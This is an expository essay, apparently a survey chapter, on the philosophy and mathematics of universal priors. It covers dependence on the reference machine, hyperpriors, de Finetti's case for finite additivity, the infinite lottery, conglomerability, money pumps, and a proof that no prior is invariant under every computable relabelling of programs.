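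Müller has since taken another approach. He and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen discuss Algorithmic Idealism, a theory in which a universal prior gives the chance that an observer in one state will find itself in another state next. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) count a statistical claim as part of the theory only if it holds for every choice of universal machine. This removes the arbitrariness by giving up every prediction that varies with the machine, such as the probability of the next bit after a thousand 1s, which differed between U and V.

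### A prior over priors

One can also average over machines with weights of one's own choosing. In the scheme of Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, a hyperprior H gives a weight to every universal machine, and predictions come from the average

P_H(x) = Σ_i H(U_i) M_(U_i)(x).

The choice of machine then becomes a choice of H. In the earlier example, machine U gives odds of about a million to one for hypothesis A, and machine V gives about the same odds against it. If H puts half its weight on each machine, the average gives A and B equal odds. If H puts 99 per cent on V, the odds are about 99 to 1 in favour of B.

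Young proves that averaging does not change the range of possible priors. Half of the proof shows that averaging adds no new priors. Each M_(U_i) is a weighted sum of semimeasures, so a weighted sum of the M_(U_i) is too, and every semimeasure still has positive weight. The average is therefore an ordinary universal mixture, and some single machine has it as its universal prior.

For the other half, take any universal mixture ξ. We want weights on the universal mixtures, all of them positive, whose average is ξ.

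1. Start with any average c that gives positive weight to every universal mixture. c is itself a semimeasure of the right kind, so it has some positive weight in ξ.
2. Choose a positive number δ smaller than that weight, and remove δ of c from ξ. What remains, rescaled by 1/(1 − δ), still gives positive weight to every semimeasure, so it is another universal mixture, ξ′.
3. Then ξ = (1 − δ) ξ′ + δ c. The right-hand side is an average over universal mixtures, with most of the weight on ξ′ and the rest spread as in c.

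Choosing a hyperprior can give any prior that choosing a machine can, including V's. Young accepts this and writes that his method depends on the hyperprior as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. Adding another level of weights, on hyperpriors, would not help either, since averages of universal mixtures are also universal mixtures.

The hyperprior adds a way to learn from many separate sequences. After each sequence, each machine's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave that sequence, so machines that predict badly lose influence. If the sequences come independently from a source with weight h in the hyperprior, the total excess loss stays below log₂(1/h) bits, however many sequences there are. Predictions for the first sequences may still be bad if h is tiny.

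### Universal predictors that no machine produces

Choosing a machine does not cover all the candidate priors. The error bound for prediction depends on dominance. One semimeasure dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other gives it. A semimeasure is universally dominant if a program can approximate it from below and it dominates all others that can be approximated this way. Every universal prior is universally dominant, but Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that some universally dominant semimeasures are not the universal prior of any machine.

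The difference lies in the missing probability, the amount by which M(x0) + M(x1) falls short of M(x). A universal machine can run an instruction such as "run program p until it has printed n bits, then stop". This instruction adds a fixed number of bits and a description of n to the length of p. Programs that print an n-bit string x and then print nothing more therefore account for at least a fraction c × 2^(−K(n)) of M(x), for some positive constant c. The missing probability is thus greater than zero after every string, for every universal prior.

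A simple change to any universally dominant semimeasure produces a dominant predictor that breaks this rule. The change halves the probability of every string of two or more bits and sets the probability of each possible first bit to exactly one half. Halving preserves dominance, and no probability is missing at the start. Wood and colleagues have thus found predictors that share the guarantees of universal induction without coming from any reference machine. Their result concerns which priors exist and does not increase the disagreement between any two machines. It does show that someone who successfully argued for a particular machine would still need a reason to use a machine at all.

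### Accepting the dependence

Sterkenburg places universal induction within the tradition in probability that goes back to Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Leonard Savage, which expects no neutral starting point. On this view, rationality requires coherent beliefs and a rule for updating them, but not any particular prior. The prior expresses one's inductive assumptions, which suit only some circumstances and can't be justified absolutely. Sterkenburg argues that this is also true of universal induction, which had seemed to be an exception.

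His argument develops Putnam's proof that no computable method can learn every computable sequence. A program can approximate M_U(x) from below, but a predictor needs the ratio M_U(x1)/M_U(x), and improving the lower bounds on both quantities can raise or lower their ratio.

Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal argument to show that no program can approximate these predictions from below. If a program could, we could use it to search through longer and longer runs of 1s for a point where the probability of another 1 is above one half. The search would succeed, because M_U learns the sequence of all 1s. We could then put a 0 at that point, continue with 1s, and search again, repeating this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, so M_U should converge on it, but this contradicts the fact that M_U gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often. Putnam's two demands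 therefore still conflict when a program only has to approximate the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg finds that moving to less computable methods doesn't resolve the conflict either.

Sterkenburg also notes that for every pair of universal predictors, there are infinite sequences on which their predictions do not converge. The error bound allows this because such sequences have probability zero under every computable source. Relying on convergence therefore means assuming that the world is computable, which he counts as an inductive assumption too, though a very general one.

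Defenders often say that the preference for short programs justifies Occam's razor, and this could be a reason to trust universal priors despite their differences. Sterkenburg replies that dominance alone secures convergence. Feeding universal machines bits from a biased coin instead of a fair one generates the same class of priors, and a program's probability then depends on more than its length.

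Sterkenburg's practical objection is to the advice that real predictors should approximate universal induction. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine on which that predictor counts as an approximation, by making the predictor's program the only one that runs within the time allowed. The advice therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone chooses a machine. Anyone arguing for a particular machine would have to say which patterns to expect first, and Sterkenburg thinks that such arguments look like arguments for particular inductive biases. His example is a recent finding in machine learning that randomly chosen neural networks tend to compute functions that a common compression algorithm can shorten. He considers this an interesting discovery about one bias, but sees little use in describing it as an approximation to "the" universal prior.

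This view seems right for predictors that people can build. It is less damaging to the uncomputable ideal, because a defender can answer that computability is a much weaker assumption than most priors contain, and that data remove the effect of the prior's other assumptions. That answer does not work for AIXI, because the dogmatic prior keeps its influence even in computable environments.

Solomonoff came to accept the dependence on the reference machine, and in his later work he treated the machine as a way to encode what a predictor already knows. Someone with good reason to expect a change after a thousand steps could express that expectation by using V.

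Young's scheme makes this idea precise. Conditioning a hyperprior on a set of observed sequences gives, up to a constant factor, the universal prior of some machine, so learning from those sequences has the same effect on later predictions as switching to another machine. A predictor must still start from some machine before it has learned anything, and its experience cannot determine which one.

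## The view that coherence requires only finite additivity

A predictor with no experience might give every program the same probability. Countable additivity rules this out, but de Finetti denied that rational belief has to obey that axiom. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (Regazzini 2012) dates his view to the second half of 1929, when he was reconsidering some of his own results on random functions. His 1930 paper on limits in probability theory led to a public exchange with Maurice Fréchet, in which de Finetti insisted that anyone who claims a property for probability should prove it from a stated idea of what probability is.

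In *La prévision* (1937), known in English as "Foresight", de Finetti identified a person's probabilities with the prices at which that person would bet.

### Prices that cannot guarantee a loss

Let P(E) be a person's price for a bet that pays 1 if the event E happens and nothing otherwise. An opponent chooses any stake c, positive or negative, and the person must pay c × P(E) in exchange for c if E happens. A negative c means that the person sells the bet. The prices are coherent if no finite set of these bets guarantees the person a loss.

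Suppose that the prices cover a collection of events which, for any members E and F, also contains "not E" and "E or F". De Finetti's theorem, which Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, also sets out, says that the prices are coherent exactly when they meet these conditions:

- An event that is certain to happen has price 1.
- No price is negative.
- P(E or F) = P(E) + P(F) whenever E and F exclude each other.

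Half of the proof shows how an opponent can exploit any violation.

1. If a certain event has a price above 1, the opponent sells the person a bet on it. The person pays more than 1 and gets 1 back. If the price is below 1, the opponent buys the bet instead.
2. If P(E) is negative, the opponent buys a bet on E. The person has to pay the opponent to take the bet, and then pays out another 1 if E happens.
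3. Suppose E and F exclude each other, with prices of 0.2 each, but the price of "E or F" is 0.5. The opponent sells the person a bet on "E or F" and buys separate bets on E and on F. The payouts cancel in every case, so the person loses 0.1. If the price of "E or F" is too low, the opponent makes the opposite trades.

The other half shows that prices which meet the conditions are safe. Finitely many bets, on events E_1 to E_n, divide the possibilities into finitely many cases A_1 to A_m, according to which of the events happen. Consider the kth bet, with stake c_k. The person pays c_k × P(E_k) in every case and receives c_k in the cases where E_k happens. By finite additivity, the probabilities of those cases add up to P(E_k), so the average gain on the bet, weighted by the person's own probabilities, is c_k P(E_k) − c_k P(E_k) = 0. Writing g_j for the total gain from all the bets in case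 A_j, we get

P(A_1) g_1 + P(A_2) g_2 + … + P(A_m) g_m = 0.

The weights P(A_j) are never negative and add up to 1. If the person lost money in every case, the left side would be negative, so there is at least one case without a loss.

This proof uses no infinite sums of probabilities. Regazzini presents it as de Finetti's proof that probability need not be countably additive. De Finetti also proved that coherent prices for any collection of events can be extended coherently to any larger collection.

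The argument assumes that bets that are fair individually are also fair together. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, notes that de Finetti knew this is not strictly true, because people dislike risk. De Finetti accepted it as an approximation because the stakes can be small and the proofs of the finite rules never need more than three bets at once, as in step 3. An opponent who could place infinitely many bets could make a sure profit from an even spread, but de Finetti thought that treating infinitely many bets as jointly fair begged the question.

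He later preferred a criterion that doesn't involve an opponent. It penalizes each probability by the square of its distance from 1 if the event happens, or from 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain gets a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would get 0.50. De Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when no alternative has a lower total penalty in every case. Howson adds that arguments from accuracy also seem to need a further assumption to yield countable additivity.

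### A lottery with infinitely many tickets

De Finetti's main example against countable additivity is a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number. If you know nothing that distinguishes one ticket from another, you could set a price of 0 for a bet on each ticket and 1 for a bet that some ticket wins. These prices are coherent because any finite set of bets leaves infinitely many tickets without a bet, and if one of those wins, you neither gain nor lose. By the extension theorem, you can then set coherent prices for every other set of tickets.

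Countable additivity forbids these prices. It also requires you "to assign practically the entire probability to some finite set of events", as de Finetti put it (quoted in Bartha 2004, *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*). If ticket n has probability 2^(−n), for example, the first ten tickets have a combined probability above 99.9 per cent. If the probabilities decline more slowly, it takes more tickets to reach 99.9 per cent, but a finite number is always enough, and the infinitely many others share the rest.

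In *Theory of Probability* (1974), de Finetti called it strange that a formal axiom, countable additivity, should force us to give the tickets in an infinite list unequal probabilities instead of staying neutral. Everyone allows a uniform distribution over a thousand tickets, and also over the points of an interval. He saw no reason to treat an infinite list of tickets differently.

De Finetti objected to countable additivity as a general rule, but Howson stresses that he was willing to use it where it helped, as it often does. Bingham gives the example of a Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of random events in a fixed period. To find the probability that the number is odd, one adds the infinitely many probabilities of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and Bingham is not prepared to give up the ability to do this. De Finetti could do the same sum, but he would count the axiom as an extra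 assumption about that case. Savage similarly thought it slightly better to treat countable additivity as a special hypothesis for certain contexts than as a postulate.

Savage also settled for finite additivity because he wanted every set to have a probability, and he believed that no countably additive probability could extend ordinary length to all sets of real numbers. Liu replies that this depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts. The problem doesn't arise for programs, because there are only countably many of them, and any weights that sum to 1 give every set of programs a probability.

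### Could anyone draw such a ticket?

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach objected in 1993 that any actual process for picking a whole number would favour smaller numbers. Liu illustrates this with 1729 and 2^77,232,917 − 1, a prime with more than 23 million digits. The second number had hardly appeared anywhere before its discovery, so it is hard to imagine a procedure that was equally likely to select either.

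Bartha gives the usual reply that de Finetti's probabilities describe a person's beliefs, not a physical process. You can know that a coin is biased and still give heads a probability of one half if you don't know which way the bias goes. Similarly, for every mechanism that favours ticket 7 over ticket 12, there is another that favours 12 over 7 by the same amount. If you have no reason to expect one mechanism more than the other, you give the two tickets equal probability.

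But this argument assumes that the mechanisms deserve equal weight, and Bartha concludes that it only shifts the dispute to how the mechanisms should be weighted. Universal induction has the same difficulty, since anyone who averages over reference machines has to choose weights for them.

Bartha accepts that the tickets are equally likely but rejects the price of 0, since a bet at that price costs nothing and might pay off. He proposes comparing tickets only with each other. You would think it fair to receive 1 if ticket 7 wins and pay 1 if ticket 12 wins, with no money changing hands otherwise. You would have no price for either ticket alone, so countable additivity would not apply. Someone who wants to call two programs equally likely could take this approach, but an agent that averages over programs, as AIXI does, needs more than comparisons between pairs.

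### Howson's comparison with logic

*De finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence* (Howson 2008) gives a better reason for restricting coherence to finite sets of bets than protecting the infinite lottery, which can look like the restriction's purpose. On Howson's reading, de Finetti rejected countable additivity because it went beyond what a rule of consistency should do. De Finetti often called such rules logical but never worked out their relation to deductive logic, and Howson's defence examines that relation.

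You can't consistently believe both that all ravens are black and that this raven is white, but logic doesn't determine which belief to give up. If the rules of probability are also rules of consistency, they should likewise leave open whether some tickets in a countably infinite lottery are more likely to win than others, and which ones. Countable additivity fails this test because it rules out the opinion that every ticket is equally likely to win.

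Howson's posthumous 2024 paper describes a closer fit between finite additivity and logic. In first-order logic, the standard formal system for reasoning with "all" and "some", whatever follows from infinitely many premises already follows from finitely many of them. Finite additivity therefore ensures that anything that follows in first-order logic from statements with probability 1 also has probability 1. Only finitely many of the statements, say n, are needed as premises, and the negation of each has probability 0. The probability that at least one of them is false is at most a sum of n zeros, so all n are true with probability 1, and anything that follows from them has probability 1 too.

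In the infinite lottery, you are certain of each ticket that it will lose, but you are also certain that some ticket will win. Any finite number of these beliefs can be true together, but they can't all be true. Logics that allow infinitely long statements can express this conflict, and in the later paper Howson uses one of them to argue against the lottery he had earlier defended. The 2008 defence is therefore only as strong as the case for taking ordinary, finite logic as the model of consistency.

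### An even spread over programs

If we replace the tickets with programs, de Finetti's objection applies to universal priors. Countable additivity alone accounts for part of their preference for short programs.

Weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero along any infinite list of programs. Finite additivity allows every weight to be zero. Countable additivity requires the weights to add up to 1, so some program must have a positive weight, and all sufficiently long programs must have smaller weights than that program.

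This argument applies to lengths on any machine, since every machine has only finitely many programs of each length. The weights of hypotheses must therefore approach zero as their shortest programs get longer, whether those programs run on U or V. The axiom doesn't favour either machine or set the rate of decline, and it would allow a prior that gave a million-bit program a weight of 0.9.

Under de Finetti's rule, a person who sees no difference between programs may adopt a diffuse prior, which gives each of them probability zero. Bartha cites a complaint by the philosopher Kevin Kelly that countable additivity makes an exception to a general law far more likely in some finite stretch of the future than in all the time after it. A diffuse prior has the opposite effect. Suppose the hypotheses are that a sequence of 1s changes to 0s after n steps, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. An even spread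 over n gives probability zero to a change within any fixed number of steps, so a person who holds this prior is certain that the change will come later than any step they name.

The betting theorem also applies to ordinary universal priors. These are semimeasures, so the probability of a string x can exceed the combined probability of x0 and x1. If another bit is certain to follow x, an opponent can exploit the gap as in step 3. But if the data may stop after x, the gap is the price of a bet that they stop, and the prices are coherent. Someone who accepts de Finetti's standard therefore has a reason either to treat stopping as a real possibility or to rescale the probabilities.

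### Permission and subjectivism

De Finetti's claim about additivity is that probability may be spread evenly over infinitely many hypotheses. His subjectivism is the separate claim that probabilities are a person's own judgements and no coherent prior is privileged over the rest. *Theory of Probability* opens with the statement "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". In the same passage, reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part I)*, he compares belief in objective probabilities to belief in the cosmic ether, or in fairies and witches.

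People can hold either claim without the other. Bartha says that Howson and Urbach (in their 1993 book) and Jon Williamson interpreted probability subjectively but defended countable additivity. Someone could also accept finite additivity and believe that the only reasonable opinion for an ignorant person is to spread probability evenly.

A subjectivist would not consider the dependence on the reference machine a defect. U and V represent two people's opinions about what to expect after a thousand 1s, and both opinions are coherent. A subjectivist would also have to accept the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI keeps taking action 0 because other actions might be punished in an environment that nobody has evidence for. That agent's beliefs about its environment may be foolish, but they don't expose it to a sure loss.

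Someone who wants a machine-free AIXI needs the claim that coherence requires only finite additivity, because without it there is no even prior to put into the agent's definition. The claim allows even spreads as coherent priors, but every universal prior, including V's, remains coherent too, and AIXI's definition needs one particular prior. A machine-free agent therefore requires a stronger principle, that anyone with no reason to distinguish between programs must spread belief evenly over them. It also requires the even spread to be the same on every machine, which the betting theorem doesn't establish.

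De Finetti's subjectivism conflicts with the stronger principle, because that principle would privilege one prior. Liu asks why symmetry should bind a rational person at all. Someone who only claims that an even spread is permissible can leave that question open, but a defender of machine-free AIXI has to answer it. The defender can use de Finetti's theorem in the answer, but not his philosophy of probability.

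## The view that rational belief must be countably additive

If rational belief must be countably additive, it cannot be spread evenly over all programs, so universal induction must give them unequal weights. Nobody can have a duty to hold irrational beliefs. A defender of countable additivity would therefore reject the machine-free AIXI without first asking whether symmetry between programs obliges anyone to weight them equally.

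### Selling a bet on every ticket

In the infinite lottery, a person who follows de Finetti prices a bet on each ticket at 0. Suppose an opponent takes a bet on every ticket, each paying 1 if that ticket wins. The person receives nothing for these bets and is certain to lose 1, because some ticket will win.

Jon Williamson gave a general version of this argument in 1999, which Bartha restates. Let p_n be the price of a bet on ticket n, and let s be the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + …. Finite additivity prevents s from exceeding 1. Someone who sells a bet on every ticket takes in s and pays out 1, so if s is less than 1, the seller is sure to lose 1 − s. At prices of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, s is 1/2 and so is the loss. Howson adds that countable additivity is also enough to prevent a sure loss, provided only a finite sum changes hands.

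De Finetti thought this begged the question by treating infinitely many bets as jointly fair. If the person sells bets on any finite number of tickets for 0 each, they expect to lose nothing, because the probability that one of those tickets wins is 0. But bets on all the tickets together amount to a bet that some ticket wins, which the person prices at 1, so they would refuse to sell the whole package for 0.

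However, de Finetti's own argument for finite additivity makes the same assumption for up to three small bets. The two arguments differ in the number of bets rather than the size of the stakes, since with payouts of a penny, only one penny changes hands in the infinite lottery. Howson thinks the assumption may be little more questionable for infinitely many bets than for a few, so anyone who dismisses Williamson's argument for making it should also have some doubts about de Finetti's theorem.

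Bartha accepts Williamson's argument but keeps the tickets equally likely by comparing them with each other instead of pricing them. To make such comparisons precise, he defines the relative betting quotient of B compared with A as the number k for which it is fair, at any stake, to receive k if A happens and pay 1 if B happens. If A and B have ordinary prices p and q, with p above 0, then k is q/p. For any two tickets in the lottery, k is 1.

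These quotients obey most of the usual rules. For example, if B and C cannot both happen, their quotients compared with A add up to the quotient for "B or C" compared with A. But Williamson's argument would apply again if each ticket had a quotient of 0 compared with the event that some ticket wins, so Bartha leaves that quotient undefined. A bet that an even-numbered ticket wins can still have a price of 1/2. On his account, prices must be countably additive wherever they exist.

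He allows this exception only where nothing relevant distinguishes the possibilities, and he doubts that hypotheses about data meet this condition. Let H_n be the hypothesis that the first 0 in a sequence comes at step n. H_n implies that the first n − 1 bits are 1s, so H_1,000 specifies many more bits than H_10. If flips of a fair coin produced the sequence, H_n would have probability 2^(−n), so an even spread over these hypotheses rules out the coin in advance. Under an even spread, no number of 1s can confirm that the sequence is all 1s either, because the spread already puts the first 0 later than any given step. The same doubt applies to programs, since they differ in what they print and how much of the data they explain.

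### Conclusions known in advance

A second argument for countable additivity concerns learning. Suppose you know that tomorrow's barometer reading, whatever it is, will make your probability for rain at least 0.7. Then it seems your probability should already be at least 0.7. This is an instance of conglomerability, the condition that an event's probability lies within the range of its conditional probabilities over a partition (a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true).

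Countable additivity guarantees conglomerability for any countable partition H_1, H_2, H_3, …, because

P(E) = P(H_1) P(E | H_1) + P(H_2) P(E | H_2) + P(H_3) P(E | H_3) + …

The weights P(H_n) add up to 1, so P(E) is an average of the conditional probabilities and can't lie outside their range. Without countable additivity, the weights may add up to less than 1, and the equation can fail. In *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, Stinchcombe (1997) reports that a finitely additive probability violates conglomerability for some partition exactly when it is not countably additive. Howson gives the same result under some quite general conditions.

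Suppose that a machine draws two positive whole numbers, X and Y, independently and with every number equally likely. If you see that X is 7, you are certain that Y is larger, because the numbers from 1 to 7 have a combined probability of 0. You would be just as certain whatever value X had, so by conglomerability you should be certain that Y is larger before you see X. The same argument with Y seen first implies that you should also be certain in advance that X is larger. You can't consistently be certain of both, so this prior violates conglomerability. If two people shared it and each saw one of the numbers, each would bet at any odds that the other number was larger.

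One could object to this example because every exact value of X has probability 0, so the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. The conditional probabilities come instead from the assumption that the draws are independent. The mathematician Lester Dubins sent de Finetti an example that avoids this objection and works for programs as well as numbers.

Suppose a fair coin decides how a machine chooses a program. On heads, the machine chooses each program p with a positive probability w(p), which is p's weight under the reference machine U, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. On tails, it chooses evenly from all programs. You then learn which program it chose.

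1. The probability of heads and p is (1/2) × w(p), which is positive.
2. The probability of tails and p is (1/2) × 0 = 0.
3. Given p, the probability of heads is therefore (1/2) w(p) / ((1/2) w(p) + 0) = 1.

This is true of every program. A program of a million bits has a tiny weight on U, but that weight is still greater than 0. You can therefore predict that you will be certain of heads once you learn which program it is, even though you now give heads a probability of 1/2. The same would happen with the weights of V, or of any other machine that gives every program a positive weight.

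Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld called this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in a 1996 paper of that name. It makes information look harmful. Suppose you hold a bet that pays 1 on tails, which is worth 1/2 to you now. You know you would sell it for a penny after hearing the program's name, so by your present opinions you should be willing to pay almost 1/2 not to hear it.

Less precise information can have the opposite effect. Stinchcombe takes an example from David Heath and William Sudderth in which the prior for an unknown integer is an equal mixture of two distributions. One is countably additive and gives the even numbers probability 1/2, and the other is uniform over the even numbers. The observed number is either just above or just below the unknown one, each with probability 1/2. Learning only that the observed number is odd raises the probability of the uniform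 distribution from 1/2 to 2/3. But learning which odd number it is lowers that probability to 0, whatever the number is.

Dubins's example did not trouble de Finetti, who said that such surprises arise in every field that passes from the finite to the infinite and "are called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein 2001) also describes the conclusion as only "seemingly paradoxical".

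De Finetti also suggested a better way to bet. In the version with programs, you choose a length limit, then bet on heads if the named program is within it and on tails if the program is longer. Suppose programs of up to a thousand bits have 99.9 per cent of the total weight on U. With a thousand-bit limit, you are right with probability 0.999 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, or 0.9995 overall. Someone who follows the conditional probabilities always bets on heads and is right half the time. A longer limit would improve on 0.9995, and no limit is best because a longer one always does better. Howson accepts this as a betting strategy but thinks it hides a real inconsistency between the prior and the conditional probabilities.

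A stronger defence is that countable additivity does not guarantee conglomerability in every partition either. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1984 that any probability that admits uncountable partitions, countably additive or not, violates conglomerability in at least one partition. So a violation alone can't show that a prior is irrational. But there are only countably many programs and finite strings of data, so countable additivity rules out foregone conclusions about anything universal induction could learn from a finite observation.

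### Howson's change of mind

In 2014 Howson still accepted the infinite lottery and concluded from Dubins's example that conditioning fails as a general rule. He used a principle of reflection, which Bas van Fraassen had introduced in 1984. If you know that a sound method will lead you to a certain probability, you should adopt that probability now. Applied to the example with programs, the argument runs as follows:

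1. You know that conditioning on the program's name will make your probability of heads 1.
2. If conditioning is a sound method here, your probability of heads should be 1 already.
3. But you know that the coin is fair, and it would be absurd to have to ignore that.
4. So conditioning is not a sound method here.

In his posthumous 2024 paper, Howson called this solution "a strategy of despair", because conditioning is how Bayesians learn from experience. Universal induction and AIXI also learn by conditioning, so they would lose a great deal. A diffuse prior that could not be combined with conditioning could not replace the universal prior until someone supplied another rule for learning.

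The later paper keeps conditioning and rejects the lottery. Finite additivity ensures that if each of finitely many statements has probability 1, they are all true together with probability 1. Howson extends this to countably many statements. He calls the extended rule the C-minus rule and presents it as the weakest rule under which anything that follows from countably many statements that each have probability 1 also has probability 1.

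The C-minus rule excludes Dubins's example. For each program p, the probability that the coin landed tails and the machine chose p is 0, so the statement "if the machine chose p, the coin landed heads" has probability 1. By the rule, all of these statements are true together with probability 1. The machine certainly chose some program, so the coin landed heads with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is fair. The rule also excludes the infinite lottery. Each ticket loses with probability 1, so by the rule all the tickets lose with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption that one of them wins.

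One might ask why the rule covers only countable collections. If it also covered uncountable ones, it would prohibit even the uniform distribution over the points of an interval, because each point has probability 0. Howson answers that nobody measures a quantity to an exact point. A measurement gives an interval of positive length, and no interval can be divided into more than countably many intervals of positive length. This gives the restriction a practical basis, though someone who believes that quantities have exact values might still find it arbitrary.

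The C-minus rule excludes a prior that gives every program probability zero, but it is weaker than countable additivity. An equal mixture of U's weights w(p) and an even spread over all programs satisfies the rule. Any set that leaves out a program p has probability at most 1 − w(p)/2, so only the set of all programs has probability 1. Yet the probabilities of the individual programs add up to only 1/2. This is the prior from Dubins's example without the coin, and a person who also has opinions about the coin breaks the rule. Universal induction with this prior would still depend on the reference machine, because half of the prior consists of U's weights.

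Howson leaves open whether we should go further and adopt countable additivity. He mentions Williamson's argument and the fact that physicists have used the axiom almost without question. He gives no weight to the intuition that a lottery should be fair. He also does not think the axiom is supported by the theorems that people with different priors come to agree, because those theorems rely on it.

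### Money pumps and missing states

Stinchcombe, an economist, requires countable additivity for a more practical reason. Economists do not want to model markets with agents from whom others can extract unlimited money. Savage's theory of rational choice implies probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive, and Stinchcombe collects several ways in which agents with such probabilities go wrong.

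The mildest failure is indifference between a better option and a worse one. Suppose one option pays 1/n if the number drawn is n, and another always pays 0. The first is better whatever the number is. But under an even spread, the number exceeds any given bound with probability 1, so the payment is below any given positive amount with probability 1. The expected payment is therefore 0, and the agent is indifferent. Stinchcombe considers this a small failure because, for any fixed positive amount, the probability that the better option pays at least that much more is 0.

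Ernest Adams constructed a more damaging case in 1962. An agent's prior for a whole number is an equal mixture of the weights 2^(−n) and an even spread, so the number n has probability 2^(−(n+1)). For each n, an opponent offers a gamble that pays the agent 2^(−(n+1)) regardless of the number and costs the agent 0.9 if the number is n. The expected gain is 2^(−(n+1)) × (1 − 0.9), which is positive. The first gamble, for example, pays 0.25 and has an expected cost of 0.225. The agent wants each gamble, and any finite set of them has a positive expected gain. But if the agent accepts them all, the payments add up to 0.5 and the cost is 0.9 whichever number comes up, so the agent is certain to lose 0.4.

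The agent's prior over numbers in this example satisfies the C-minus rule from Howson's proposal, so the rule is not enough to protect an agent that accepts infinitely many gambles. The agent here strictly prefers to take each gamble, whereas the bets in Williamson's argument were merely fair.

Seidenfeld and Schervish give another money pump, which needs only two trades. A machine draws a positive integer by a method that depends on the toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine draws each number n with probability 2^(−n). If it lands tails, a second fair coin is tossed to select either those same probabilities or an even spread over the positive integers. The agent holds a gamble that pays 60 if the first coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails.

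1. Before the draw, the gamble is worth 30 to the agent, so the agent will pay 1 to exchange it for a sure payment of 35.
2. The machine announces n. The probability of heads and n is 2^(−n)/2, and that of tails and n is 2^(−n)/4, so the agent now gives heads a probability of 2/3.
3. The gamble is now worth 40, so the agent will pay another 1 to exchange the 35 for it.

The agent ends up with the original gamble and has lost 2, whichever number the machine announces. De Finetti's theorem on finite sets of bets does not rule this out, because the opponent must be ready to make the second exchange for every possible n. If the opponent can make it only for numbers up to some limit, the loss is no longer certain. However high the limit is, the number exceeds it with a probability of at least 1/4, and the agent then keeps the 35. Defenders of finite additivity can therefore say that this money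 pump also depends on an infinite set of offers, although the agent accepts only two of them.

Stinchcombe restores countable additivity by adding states to the agent's model. In Adams's example, the probabilities of the individual numbers add up to only 1/2, so Stinchcombe assigns the missing half to new states that lie beyond all the whole numbers. Every event in the original model keeps its probability, and the extended probability is countably additive. A single new state, such as "infinity", would not be enough, because the missing half is spread evenly over the numbers and can be divided into events of arbitrarily small probability. The new states must allow the same divisions.

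In the larger model, the option that pays 1/n pays nothing in the new states. An even spread puts all the probability on those states, so the agent is right to be indifferent. In Adams's example, the agent always receives 0.5 and loses 0.9 with probability 1/2, for an expected gain of 0.05. In the example by Seidenfeld and Schervish, the numbers have a combined probability of 3/4, and the new states, which the agent overlooked by considering only the announced numbers, have the other 1/4. Heads has a probability of 2/3 given any number and 0 in the new states, so its overall probability is still 1/2.

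The repair leaves some sets of states in the larger model without a probability, so the agent no longer has an opinion about everything. The smallest model that works is also a very large and peculiar mathematical space. De Finetti rejected the approach, complaining that it assigns the missing probability to "new fictitious entities" to make the probabilities add up. Stinchcombe thinks we should regard the new states as initially unobserved but no less real. He concedes that the money pumps also require infinite constructions, so one could call them fictitious too.

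When the prior is spread evenly over programs, this repair gives all of the probability to the new states. Each program has probability zero, so under countable additivity the set of all programs does too. Since the new states are not programs, on Stinchcombe's reading a person with a diffuse prior is certain that no program is the right one. This contradicts universal induction's assumption that some program generates the data. De Finetti would read the same prior as certainty that one of the programs is right, combined with complete ignorance about which.

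## Whether any prior treats all machines alike

Universal induction needs a reference machine unless its prior is machine-neutral, meaning that it stays the same when the hypotheses are re-encoded for a different machine. A diffuse prior is neutral between U and V, the two machines that gave million-to-one odds in opposite directions after a thousand 1s. U and V differ only in which of two programs prints A and which prints B. A diffuse prior gives every finite set of programs probability zero, so exchanging two programs changes none of its probabilities, and the opposing odds disappear.

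The probabilities of A and B then depend on the programs that U and V both run through W. But W could be any universal machine, and two choices of W can differ on infinitely many programs.

### Relabelling the programs

We can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. A relabelling gives each program a new number, using every number exactly once, and it is computable if a program can work out the new numbers. For any computable relabelling, we can build a machine that takes a new number, recovers the old one and runs the corresponding program on U. This machine can do everything that U can. A prior over program numbers that is the same on all machines must therefore give a set of numbers the same probability before and after every computable relabelling.

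No finitely additive prior treats all machines alike. To prove this, group the numbers by their remainder when divided by 3. Let R_0 = {3, 6, 9, …}, R_1 = {1, 4, 7, …}, and R_2 = {2, 5, 8, …}.

1. Move the members of R_0, in order, onto all the members of R_0 and R_1, so that 3 goes to 1, 6 to 3, 9 to 4 and 12 to 6. Move all other numbers, in order, onto R_2, so that 1 goes to 2, 2 to 5, 4 to 8 and 5 to 11. This is a computable relabelling.
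2. It carries R_0 onto the union of R_0 and R_1. If the prior is unchanged, P(R_0) = P(R_0) + P(R_1), so P(R_1) is 0.
3. The same argument with the classes exchanged shows that P(R_0) and P(R_2) are also 0.
4. Every number is in one of the three classes, so their probabilities must add up to 1. But they add up to 0.

The proof adds only three probabilities, so it still holds if the prior is only finitely additive. Averaging over machines, as Müller and Young tried to do, doesn't avoid the problem either, because a uniform distribution over machines would also have to stay the same under every renumbering of them.

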